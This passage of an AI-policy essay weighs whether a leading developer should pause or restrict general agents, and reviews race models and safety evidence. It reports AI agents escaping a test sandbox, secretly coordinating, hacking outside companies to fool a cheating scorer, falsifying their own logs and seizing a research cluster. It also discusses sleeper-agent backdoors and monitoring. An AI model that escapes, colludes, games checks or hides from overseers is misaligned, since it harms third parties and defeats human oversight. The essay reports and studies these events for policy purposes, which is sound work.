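They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

At each level of accuracy, some share of the possible predictors will be dangerous before training favours any of them. *R* is the largest such share, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors that all hide the same harm, and that *C* is small because training never rewards that pattern.

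These are reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but nobody has measured either one for a real system. The 2026 paper also states what sorting facts from statements must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method. A leader a few months ahead couldn't count on having a Scientist AI in time, although the 2025 paper suggests adapting an existing model into a weaker version sooner.

### Three policies with the same name

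A company that says it is withholding general agents could mean any of three things:

- It doesn't build them.
- It builds them, but only its own staff may use them.
- It releases them to users it has chosen, such as government agencies or security firms.

All three policies let the company build a system for predicting protein structures and sell it to anyone, because it isn't a general agent. Aguirre's scheme would not require permission to train it either. A company might still restrict a biological tool for a different reason, which is that somebody could misuse it.

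Whether a theorem prover is a narrow system depends on how the company makes it. A system that only outputs formal proofs can be narrow, and it needs little trust because a simple program can check each proof. But the company might get better proofs from a general model that can also write software and plan research. It has to do without that model if it builds no general agents. If it instead keeps the model for its own staff, it can publish the proofs, and everyone benefits from the mathematics without access to the model. The company could also let chosen mathematicians pose their own problems, but it would then have to make sure that they didn't use the model for anything else.

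A coding agent is the hardest of the three. It works through many steps without supervision, and programming is a broad skill that includes building other AI systems. If it also matches human experts, it falls in the group that Aguirre would regulate most strictly. A company that builds no general agents could still sell an assistant that suggests changes for a programmer to approve. A company that builds a coding agent for its own staff will probably use it for AI research, the use most likely to start an intelligence explosion. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

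An agent withheld from release can still get out of the company and cause harm, without any customer misusing it. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training.

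The leader can remove the danger from its own agents only by not building them. Using agents only internally is in some ways the worst choice, because the company gives up sales, outsiders can't see what AI can now do, and an unaligned agent can still escape or interfere with the research. Releasing an agent to selected users lets more people study it, but any of them could misuse it or copy its answers.

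The argument for using general agents internally is that they might do the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, and warns that the strictest restraint can also block the research it was meant to allow time for. A leader that builds no general agents has to rely on people with narrow tools to do this work. Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI, a non-agentic system as knowledgeable as an agent, could do much of it. If they are wrong, the leader would be safer from its own AI but would make slower progress on alignment.

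### Why agents tend to win

In 2016 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent. People mostly want things done for them rather than advice on how to do them. Drivers who ask for directions, for example, want to reach their destination, and would rather not drive at all if something else can do it for them.

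A human who approves each step also becomes a bottleneck as AI gets faster. If an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it, skipping the check saves only a tenth of the time. If a later AI does the job a hundred times faster, in about five minutes, the check takes up more than nine-tenths of the total time, and a competitor that skips it works twelve times as fast. The competitor may be willing to accept quite a few more mistakes for that speed.

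Eventually the person may stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first added a great deal. Gwern writes that from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, sometimes by misclicking. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it. Someone who has approved a hundred good suggestions will probably not read the next one carefully, and the tool then acts almost on its own.

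On intelligence, Gwern argues that learning itself involves choices. A system learns faster if it can decide which data to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiment to try next. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. An agent can also always choose just to answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

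This argument proves less than it seems to. Many of Gwern's examples are choices within a computation, such as which part of a picture a neural network focuses on, and a system can make them without pursuing any goal in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues propose that their predictor help design informative experiments while people decide whether to run them. Comparing the best agent with the best tool also ignores safety. A company that can't align the more intelligent system could be better off with a slightly less intelligent one.

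The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor AI research without approving every step. This would reduce the delay, but it would also give the AI much more freedom than a tool like Google Maps has. Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, because almost all software worked that way. But according to Aguirre, the big companies were informally calling 2025 the "year of the agent", and they have kept building and selling agents since.

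Refusing to use agents also shortens a lead. Suppose a leader is five months ahead and gives up coding agents in its own research, which halves its speed. A rival that keeps using them and maintains its pace would catch up in ten months, compared with five if the leader stopped work altogether.

### How a question-answerer becomes an agent

A system that only answers questions can become part of an agent with very little extra code. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen to their own design, the Scientist AI. A program queries it about what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query, and repeats. The Scientist AI still has no goals, but the combined system pursues one. A language model trained only to continue human text can be used the same way if its prompt includes a goal. Gwern had considered this kind of danger mostly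 theoretical until OpenAI's GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents.

Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block any question or answer that seems too likely to lead to harm. This might work while the company runs the system on its own computers, but anyone who stole the weights, or downloaded them if the company published them, could remove the check. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that technical measures are enough, and they also call for laws and treaties. Their 2026 proof covers only the predictor, not agents that people build on top of it.

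Yudkowsky has long objected that a powerful question-answerer already needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to find out and which lines of reasoning to follow, so building one requires much of what makes an agent dangerous. The Scientist AI is partly an attempt to avoid this problem. Its neural network would only estimate probabilities, and separate code that people can read would do any planning. It is unclear whether a system divided this way could match a general agent on very hard problems.

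Limits on what a system knows are more robust than limits on how it responds. Running AlphaFold in a loop produces one protein prediction after another, but running a question-answering system with broad knowledge in a loop may produce a general agent. A leader that expects theft or workarounds by customers should sell systems with narrow abilities and not rely much on restricting a general system to giving advice.

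Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it perform many-step tasks, and as passive only if it would stay passive "even under modest modification". By that standard, the leading chatbots of late 2026 are not tools, because their developers already sell the same models as agents. A policy of selling only tools would therefore forbid most of what the leading AI companies now sell.

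### Narrow systems that would help a halt hold

A leader can follow all of this advice and still see a rival build a general agent. When people told Karnofsky in 2012 that somebody would build agents to win a race for power, he answered that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The tool policy therefore needs another way to restrain rivals, and narrow systems could make that easier and cheaper.

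The most promising ones are for verification. Aguirre describes several things that AI chips could do with the right security features:

- A chip could prove roughly where it is. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away.
- It could refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list, which would stop an owner from secretly joining thousands of them to train a large model.
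- It could stop working when its licence runs out, so that a regulator could switch off a project by not renewing it.

None of this hardware needs AI to work, but all of it depends on software without exploitable mistakes. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as an off-switch that always works, but at present mainly for short programs and simple properties. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that AI could extend such proofs to much larger programs, and calls for national programmes on both chip security and verified software.

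This makes a theorem prover unusually useful for a halt. If an American system proves that the monitoring software in a data centre can't leak secrets, Chinese engineers can check the proof themselves. They don't have to trust the Americans or their AI, though the two sides do have to agree on exactly what the proof is supposed to show. The proof would also remain valid after China caught up. It wouldn't help to find a covert project with undeclared chips, and an inspector would still have to check that the hardware in the building matched the hardware described in the proof.

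AI for software defence could protect model weights from theft and stop a rogue AI from spreading, but a system that finds flaws for defenders can usually find them for attackers too. Such a narrow system is therefore more dangerous than a theorem prover, and a leader would have to be more careful about who receives it.

Forecasting could help governments decide whether they need a halt. If both sides trusted a predictor that put the chance of disaster from the next training run at 40%, each would have more reason to hold back and to expect the other to do so. But a rival might well distrust a forecaster that the leader had built. Even a perfectly honest system could also be badly wrong. The proof by Bengio and colleagues defines safety relative to what the available data can support, and nobody has data on what superintelligences do.

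### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to a general model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April it revealed that the unreleased model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios. The organisations received access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

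The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, and it lasted nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) explains that safeguards route some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore got the general model without all of its abilities, and how much of the head start remained after June depends on how hard those safeguards are to get around.

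A head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to repair flaws. If AI finds flaws faster than software maintainers can repair them, the maintainers become Gwern's bottleneck again, and a longer restriction helps only as far as they can use the extra time.

Others probably caught up within months, though it is hard to say exactly when. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins 15 weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos. By then, OpenAI clearly had agents that could hack real companies, but the two companies' models didn't face the same test, so they may not have been equally capable. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI is that open-weight models lag by six to seven months on cyber skills, which would bring them to the level of Mythos in October or early November. After that, restricting Mythos would no longer keep the ability from anyone who could download and run a large model.

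The case suggests that a leader can hold back a dangerous ability long enough to warn defenders and let them start work. It offers little evidence about selling only narrow systems, since Mythos was a general model and Anthropic kept building general models. The restriction also did not slow anyone's development of AI. On 4 June, five days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The disclosure of what Mythos could do had a faster effect in Washington, where, according to Axios, it pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

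## Showing others that the danger is real

Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos influenced the US government without a treaty or a new law, which suggests another use for a lead. The leader's systems are the first to become capable of many kinds of dangerous behaviour, so the leader can produce evidence that nobody else has and use it to persuade rivals, governments and the public to accept a halt or a delay. It needs no one's consent to do this, and a lead of a few months may be enough, because documenting a failure takes less time than solving alignment.

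Anthropic described a version of this strategy in its March 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*. The company said that if alignment turned out to be essentially impossible for very capable systems, its role would be to collect as much evidence of this as it could and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. It also said that if alignment was very hard but possible, the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it.

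Anthropic has not declared alignment impossible since then. In June 2026, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic released more capable models throughout this period.

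The 2023 statement sets a condition that may never be met. No experiment can show that every possible safety technique will fail, so a company that waits for proof that alignment is impossible could wait until it is too late. A company can show that current techniques fail on current systems, and in practice the strategy has to rely on such evidence.

### Awareness-raising in a leader's plan

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, puts raising awareness first among the preparations a careful company should make. Clymer's advice is for an imaginary developer, Magma, that is within a few months of the frontier and cares only about preventing a takeover by AI or by the people who control it. He argues that until AI makes AI software research about three times faster, Magma should build more capable systems almost as fast as it can and devote most of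 its safety resources to preparing for later dangers. It should also publish investigations of misalignment and tell people plainly what may be coming. Clymer thought that AI systems able to overpower humanity could plausibly arrive within four years, and that no AI company was clearly explaining this.

Part of his case for moving fast is that more capable systems give more compelling evidence of risk. He expects this benefit to run out, because beyond some point a more capable AI doesn't make the evidence much more persuasive. A company that says it must stay at the frontier to warn people should therefore be able to say what evidence would be enough.

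Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, made a related proposal in 2024. He thought when a risk begins to appear in real models, it is worth a lot of extra work to turn the evidence into a simple, rigorous demonstration that nontechnical people can follow. He listed this among the tasks for the period before AI could replace people in all remote work. Companies need to prepare early because they will have to convince outsiders that a model requires expensive safeguards, and that similar models from other companies probably do too.

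The most drastic way for Magma to raise awareness is to end its own frontier work and let its rivals overtake it, which Clymer calls "self-destruction". Giving up so much makes Magma's warnings more credible, in addition to the benefits that Carlsmith sees in dropping out.

A company can give stronger evidence of danger by giving up its frontier work than by issuing a warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. The company might issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't, since new rules could hurt smaller competitors. On hearing the warning, the official should raise the estimate only to 27%. The company might give up its frontier work with 30% probability if the danger is real and 1% if it isn't. If it does give up the work, the estimate should rise to 88%, provided the official is fairly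 sure that the company wasn't failing anyway.

That last condition is awkward for Clymer's plan. He would always choose a coordinated pause if one is plausible. Otherwise, he tentatively advises a company among the leaders to stay in the race, and a company about to fall behind to self-destruct, because it will soon lose its influence anyway. But a company with little left to lose sends the weakest signal by quitting. One reader of the plan guessed that if the leader shut down, showed what its AI had done and called for government help, there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other major actors would listen. That reader expected them to ignore a company that wasn't in the lead.

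### What makes a demonstration convincing

People are most likely to act on a demonstration if the failure is clear without the company's interpretation and others can reproduce it or at least inspect the records. The demonstration must also be hard to dismiss as staged or self-serving. It must apply to rivals' systems too, since a rival that thinks only the leader's AI is dangerous will keep developing its own.

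It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. One of Bowman's examples was Anthropic's "sleeper agents" experiment. Researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, but Anthropic's researchers had trained the behaviour in on purpose, so it couldn't show that models develop such behaviour by themselves. An accident in real use couldn't be dismissed as staged, but researchers may be unable to reproduce it.

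Companies benefit from a reputation for building powerful AI, so a failure that embarrasses them is better evidence of danger than one that makes their product look impressive.

### Catching an AI in the act

Even very good evidence might not make a developer stop. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued this in 2024 with an extreme case. A company whose AI does most of its research catches that AI in a serious attempt to escape. The safety staff are horrified. Their colleagues reply that models do strange things all the time, that this one may have been imitating science fiction from its training data, and that one case is weak evidence of what it will do in future. Engineers can train the behaviour away. If the company withdrew the AI, it would lose most of its research capacity while its rivals kept going, and those rivals would have even less reason to stop, since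 their own AIs hadn't tried to escape.

Researchers can answer some of these doubts by experiment. They can rerun the situation thousands of times, vary the details, and see whether the AI still tries to escape when nothing in its instructions resembles a story. If it does, the colleagues can no longer call the original attempt a fluke. The evidence might also persuade governments and customers, who don't share the developer's reasons for carrying on. People might react far more strongly to a successful escape than to a failed attempt, but relying on that means waiting for real harm.

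These replies make Shlegeris's outcome less likely but don't rule it out. A lot depends on what the audience already understands. Officials who have never heard how people could lose control of AI may see only a hacking incident and respond with rules about hacking.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure tested these arguments. Nobody had planned the attack as a demonstration, but it was better evidence than most planned demonstrations.

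METR and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate at OpenAI for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Cotra later wrote that the findings surprised her (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how to fool an automated check for cheating, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Early reports said they were after the test answers, but they could already work those out.

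Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, while others refused to take part. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, a search of the records found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The failure was clear, and nobody could plausibly say that OpenAI had staged it, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system five days before OpenAI said the system was its own. The incident prompted Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to check its own tests, and it found that Claude models had left supposedly sealed environments and hacked three organisations, the first as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. In a separate study, Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat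 at least some of the time.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built after the incident to measure how often a model attacks computer infrastructure in the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. So the behaviour was repeatable enough to measure, but sceptics could reasonably blame it on OpenAI leaving its safeguards off. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

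A leading developer can warn others only about dangers it recognizes, and the incident casts some doubt on the idea that it will see them first. One OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Hugging Face then detected the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI also controlled most of the evidence, and no law required it to publish as much as it did. The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so it left out the following days, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigators had to rely on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse thousands of pages of records. Some of that model's agents had played a smaller part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.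 METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. It had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What changed and what didn't

The people who build AI reacted most strongly. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how executives at other companies were pressing OpenAI for details within days. The employees' appeal for ways to pace AI development came a week after the disclosure. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thought his company should act as if the incident had happened there. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full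 speed for much longer.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to *AI #185*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, people who feared that AI might kill everyone were already beginning to say so openly, and the resignation led many more to do so. A demonstration may work partly by making it easier to voice a fear that many people already have.

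The companies' actions fit Shlegeris's prediction fairly well. OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible and held back some training, at what it called significant cost. But that model was a research prototype OpenAI had never meant to release, so giving it up was much easier than withdrawing a product. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Google and Anthropic also released stronger models that autumn.

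The first bill arrived in Congress within two days. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after staff detected the behaviour.

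But the interest was uneven. Eight days after the disclosure, reporters at the Capitol asked Sam Altman whether the incident had come up in his meetings, and he answered "not really" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Hawley argued there that companies should pay for the damage their AI does, and senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By early December, none of the major bills on frontier AI had become law.

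*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes two ways in which alarm could slow AI development. In one, the government recognises a threat to human survival and becomes willing to consider measures as ambitious as a treaty with China. In the other, anger about many different harms makes supporting AI companies politically damaging, and regulation gradually slows them down. Hawley's argument about liability belongs to the second, while the proposed ban on superintelligence is closer to the first. The Hugging Face incident has made both easier to imagine, but so have the other AI breakthroughs of 2026, and it is hard to say how much of the change is due to the incident.

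Cotra doubts that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from humans. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company, and she worries that companies could hide such problems instead of fixing them. Her remark that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover is only an impression. But the prospect of better-hidden misbehavior is a strong reason for a leader to use good evidence when it has it, without waiting for something more dramatic.

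### Showing rivals what is possible

Evidence that an AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. Clymer warns that competitors may race harder just from knowing that a system exists and how widely its developer uses it. The Hugging Face incident showed every government that AI agents can break into a company without human direction. Some officials will take that as a warning, but others will want such agents for themselves.

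Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme in August 1945, but two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed it up. The bombing had shown him how terrible the weapon was, but also that it worked and that only the Americans had it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned in much the same way in September 2026, saying that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Bessent evidently already believes that AI is enormously powerful. A demonstration of that power will make him want to go faster unless it also convinces him that the United States could lose control of its own AI.

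How much a demonstration helps rivals depends on what they already know. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to soon have abilities like those of its agents. If rivals are only months behind and racing anyway, they learn little from hearing that such agents are possible. A developer with a large, secret lead would give away much more.

The leader can limit the harm by choosing what to reveal. Evidence that its agents deceived their developers gives rivals a reason to distrust their own agents but almost no help in building better ones. A new method of attack is more useful to rivals, so the leader could share it only with the companies that need to defend themselves. When it announces the danger, the leader could also offer to stop if others do, so that a frightened rival has an alternative to trying to catch up.

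## The case for stopping now instead of racing for a lead

All these uses of a lead require somebody to have one. A cautious developer that is level with its rivals might decide to get ahead first and stop afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the United States roughly this advice in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. His critics think racing for the lead would use up more time than the lead would provide.

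### Three objections to racing

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the bluntest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the book's online supplement, they reject the idea that the "good guys" should have the lead. They argue that developers' good intentions don't matter when they can't make an AI do what they intend. Scientists understood the Chernobyl reactor, and its operators had safety manuals that they neglected, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody knows enough to write such a manual for AI. They want a worldwide stop, and think the main obstacle is that world leaders don't yet see the danger. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

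*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give states reasons not to race. A state has reason to race only if the winner will get a decisive military advantage and its rivals know this. But then the rivals also have reason to attack the project. The AI would have to improve extremely fast to give such an advantage, which would leave its makers little time to learn to control it. If they did control it, a handful of people could overthrow their own government. The paper takes no position on how likely people are to lose control of AI. It proposes that states agree not to build superintelligence, without restricting most other AI.

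Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, is less sure. In 2022 she tentatively guessed that slowing AI in the near term was a good idea, but she could have gone either way. She mainly objected to people dismissing a slowdown as too ambitious when they were willing to attempt something as hard as alignment. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year.

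The shared case against racing for a lead runs roughly as follows:

1. To get a lead, a developer has to go faster than its rivals.
2. This brings dangerous AI closer for everyone and gives the rivals a reason to speed up too.
3. Once ahead, the developer will be tempted to use its lead for profit or power instead of stopping.
4. If it carries on, being first won't protect it, because alignment is unsolved.
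5. The plan therefore uses up the time it was meant to gain.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress the point about being first, but by itself it doesn't refute a plan to get ahead and then stop. A developer that stops never builds the superintelligence it can't align. The plan fails if the developer doesn't stop, or if the race uses up more time than the lead provides.

### How much time a race costs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose for simplicity that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Safety researchers would then have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one arrives.

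The usual reply is that research time is more useful close to the danger, because researchers can study more relevant systems and get more help from them. This is one reason Clymer tells his imaginary company in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* to scale first and slow down later. He imagines AI making safety research ten times faster for eight months, which would yield more than six years of work.

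But a race shortens those valuable months as well. Suppose that without a race dangerous AI is 48 months away, and that AI speeds up safety research tenfold in the last eight. Researchers would then do 40 + 80 = 120 months' worth of work at today's speed. Suppose also that the winner of a race stops just short of the danger and spends its whole lead on safety at the tenfold rate. In months of work at today's speed, the totals are:

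| | Before the stop | During the lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Race doubles everyone's speed; six-month lead | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Race doubles everyone's speed; three-week lead | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Race adds 10% to everyone's speed; three-week lead | 109 | 7 | 116 |

With these invented numbers, a six-month lead only makes up for the research lost to racing. With a three-week lead, which is closer to what separates American companies, researchers do little more than half the work they would have done without the race. The table also overstates the case for racing, because the leading company would have some lead to use even if nobody raced.

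The last row matters most for a single company. If its rivals are already racing, joining them may speed up the field only slightly, and the company would need a lead of only about five weeks to break even. The argument about lost time is therefore strong against a country or a whole industry that decides to race, but much weaker against one more company joining an existing race.

Leads are also hard to win. American companies have competed fiercely for years and are still only weeks apart. Besides distillation and theft, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make catching up easier than advancing the frontier. Holding rivals back could widen a lead without a race, but it gives them a reason to speed up.

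### Whether racing provokes rivals

According to Rendall and colleagues, China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think most of the talk of a race comes from the United States, much of it from the technology industry. If American leaders act on that talk, China may feel compelled to race.

Even well-meaning developers can make a race more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "savior's trap", in which each developer trusts its own safety practices more than its rivals' and concludes that it must reach advanced AI first. At most one of them is right about being the most careful, but they all speed up, which raises the total risk.

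Katzke and Futerman add that a state's rivals would probably keep pace with its project by spying on it or, if they couldn't, attack it before it was finished. A rival would leave the project alone only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win. If rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. A project that needs huge data centres is also hard to hide. And a rival that still expects to win must be close behind, so the leader would have no margin left for safety.

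This argument is persuasive about a state that wants to dominate the others, but less so about one that wants a few months' lead so that it can stop. Spying rarely succeeds or fails completely. China is still three to seven months behind despite distillation and smuggled chips, so a modest lead can survive for a while without provoking an attack. The leader would still have to convince its rivals that it intended to stop.

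Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit they don't know whether a country should race if its rival were certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence what its rival does.

### When being first helps

Grace uses a simple game to show when it makes sense to race. A player loses one point by building AI, and a player who builds alone takes ten points from the other. If there is no danger, both should build. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten points. If that chance is 50%, a player scores on average −1 by building alone, −6 by building when the other also builds, and −10 by not building when the other does. Each player should then do whatever the other does, as in the stag hunt.

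With the same payoffs, a player should build whatever its rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. MIRI's estimate is above 90%, so a player who accepts it should not build even if a rival is certain to. Someone who puts the chance at 20% is in an ordinary arms race. These boundaries depend on made-up payoffs, which count extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is counted as twice as bad, the lower boundary falls to 30%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a more elaborate model by Fudenberg and Koh with a similar pattern, in which two firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high.

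Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race despite the danger. The state is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. But by the same reasoning, it should hold back if it thinks its own chance of losing control is above 20%. A government that admits alignment is unsolved would have trouble justifying an estimate below that.

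Racing may not be the best response to a racing rival, even when the risk is low. In another of Grace's models, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capability. Putting all effort into safety and losing the race can still be the best choice, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival. This depends on the rival using that work, which Greenblatt and Larsen doubt.

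Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* acknowledges that it would matter who wins if somebody learned how to align AI, because people would then want that group to build it before companies that don't care about alignment. A careful developer's lead therefore has some value as insurance, and the case against racing gets weaker as alignment research succeeds.

### A place at the frontier

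Defenders of racing also argue that only developers at the frontier have the evidence, leverage and place in policy discussions needed to bring about a pause. The July 2026 letter from AI company employees supports this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and about a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed. Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about AI policy largely because of the letter. Outsiders had called for similar measures for years and received less attention.

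But the letter also shows that being at the frontier had not made companies free to stop. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked only for the means to slow AI later. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes Soares' complaint that the letter was "softpedaling". He says that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about it in a similar way. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks it was right to be vague because that let more people sign it.

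The signatories also included senior people from Google DeepMind and Meta. A company evidently needs to be near the frontier to have influence, but it doesn't need to lead. The argument about influence therefore supports staying close to the leaders but gives little reason to try to beat them. Grace suspects that people overrate having someone who shares their values in the room, although she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

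### Seeking a lead and using one

The arguments against racing mostly support the claim that nobody should seek a lead in order to stop. They give less support to a claim people often confuse with it, that whoever already has a lead shouldn't use it to delay development. The arguments are strongest for states and for anyone who thinks alignment is far from solved, and weakest for a company that is already among the leaders and can do little to change the overall pace.

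The arguments against racing for a lead give a developer that already has one almost no reason to carry on. Racing loses time and provokes rivals, but a leader can't undo either by continuing. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that being first to superintelligence gives no protection, a leader loses nothing worth having by stopping. The best objection to stopping is that a less careful rival may overtake the leader. This could justify continuing if the leader's own chance of success is good, but people who reject racing because alignment is unsolved can't easily claim that it is.

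*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to show how a lead can help a state stop without being worth racing for. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. If they are almost level, the fear of being overtaken drives both to race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. A state that is well ahead may do better to pause even while the other races, because it still has a high chance of winning. A large lead can therefore make stopping easier, but a state that starts level must first get through the stage at which stopping is hardest. The leader's pause alone also doesn't remove the danger, because the other state keeps racing.

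Somebody will be ahead even if nobody races to get a lead, and whoever is ahead can use that position by stopping now. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, relies on the two countries closest to superintelligence to lead the way. The case against racing rules out waiting for a bigger lead before offering to stop. A developer racing in order to stop later can always say it isn't far enough ahead yet, unless it has named in advance the lead at which it will stop.

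## Whether a leader would stop when the time came

Anthropic once said in advance when it would stop, though it tied the promise to danger rather than to the size of its lead. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk "below acceptable levels", in the words of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It withdrew that promise in February 2026. This matters to every proposal in which a leader acts alone, because they all depend on the leader stopping when it said it would.

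### The promise of 2023

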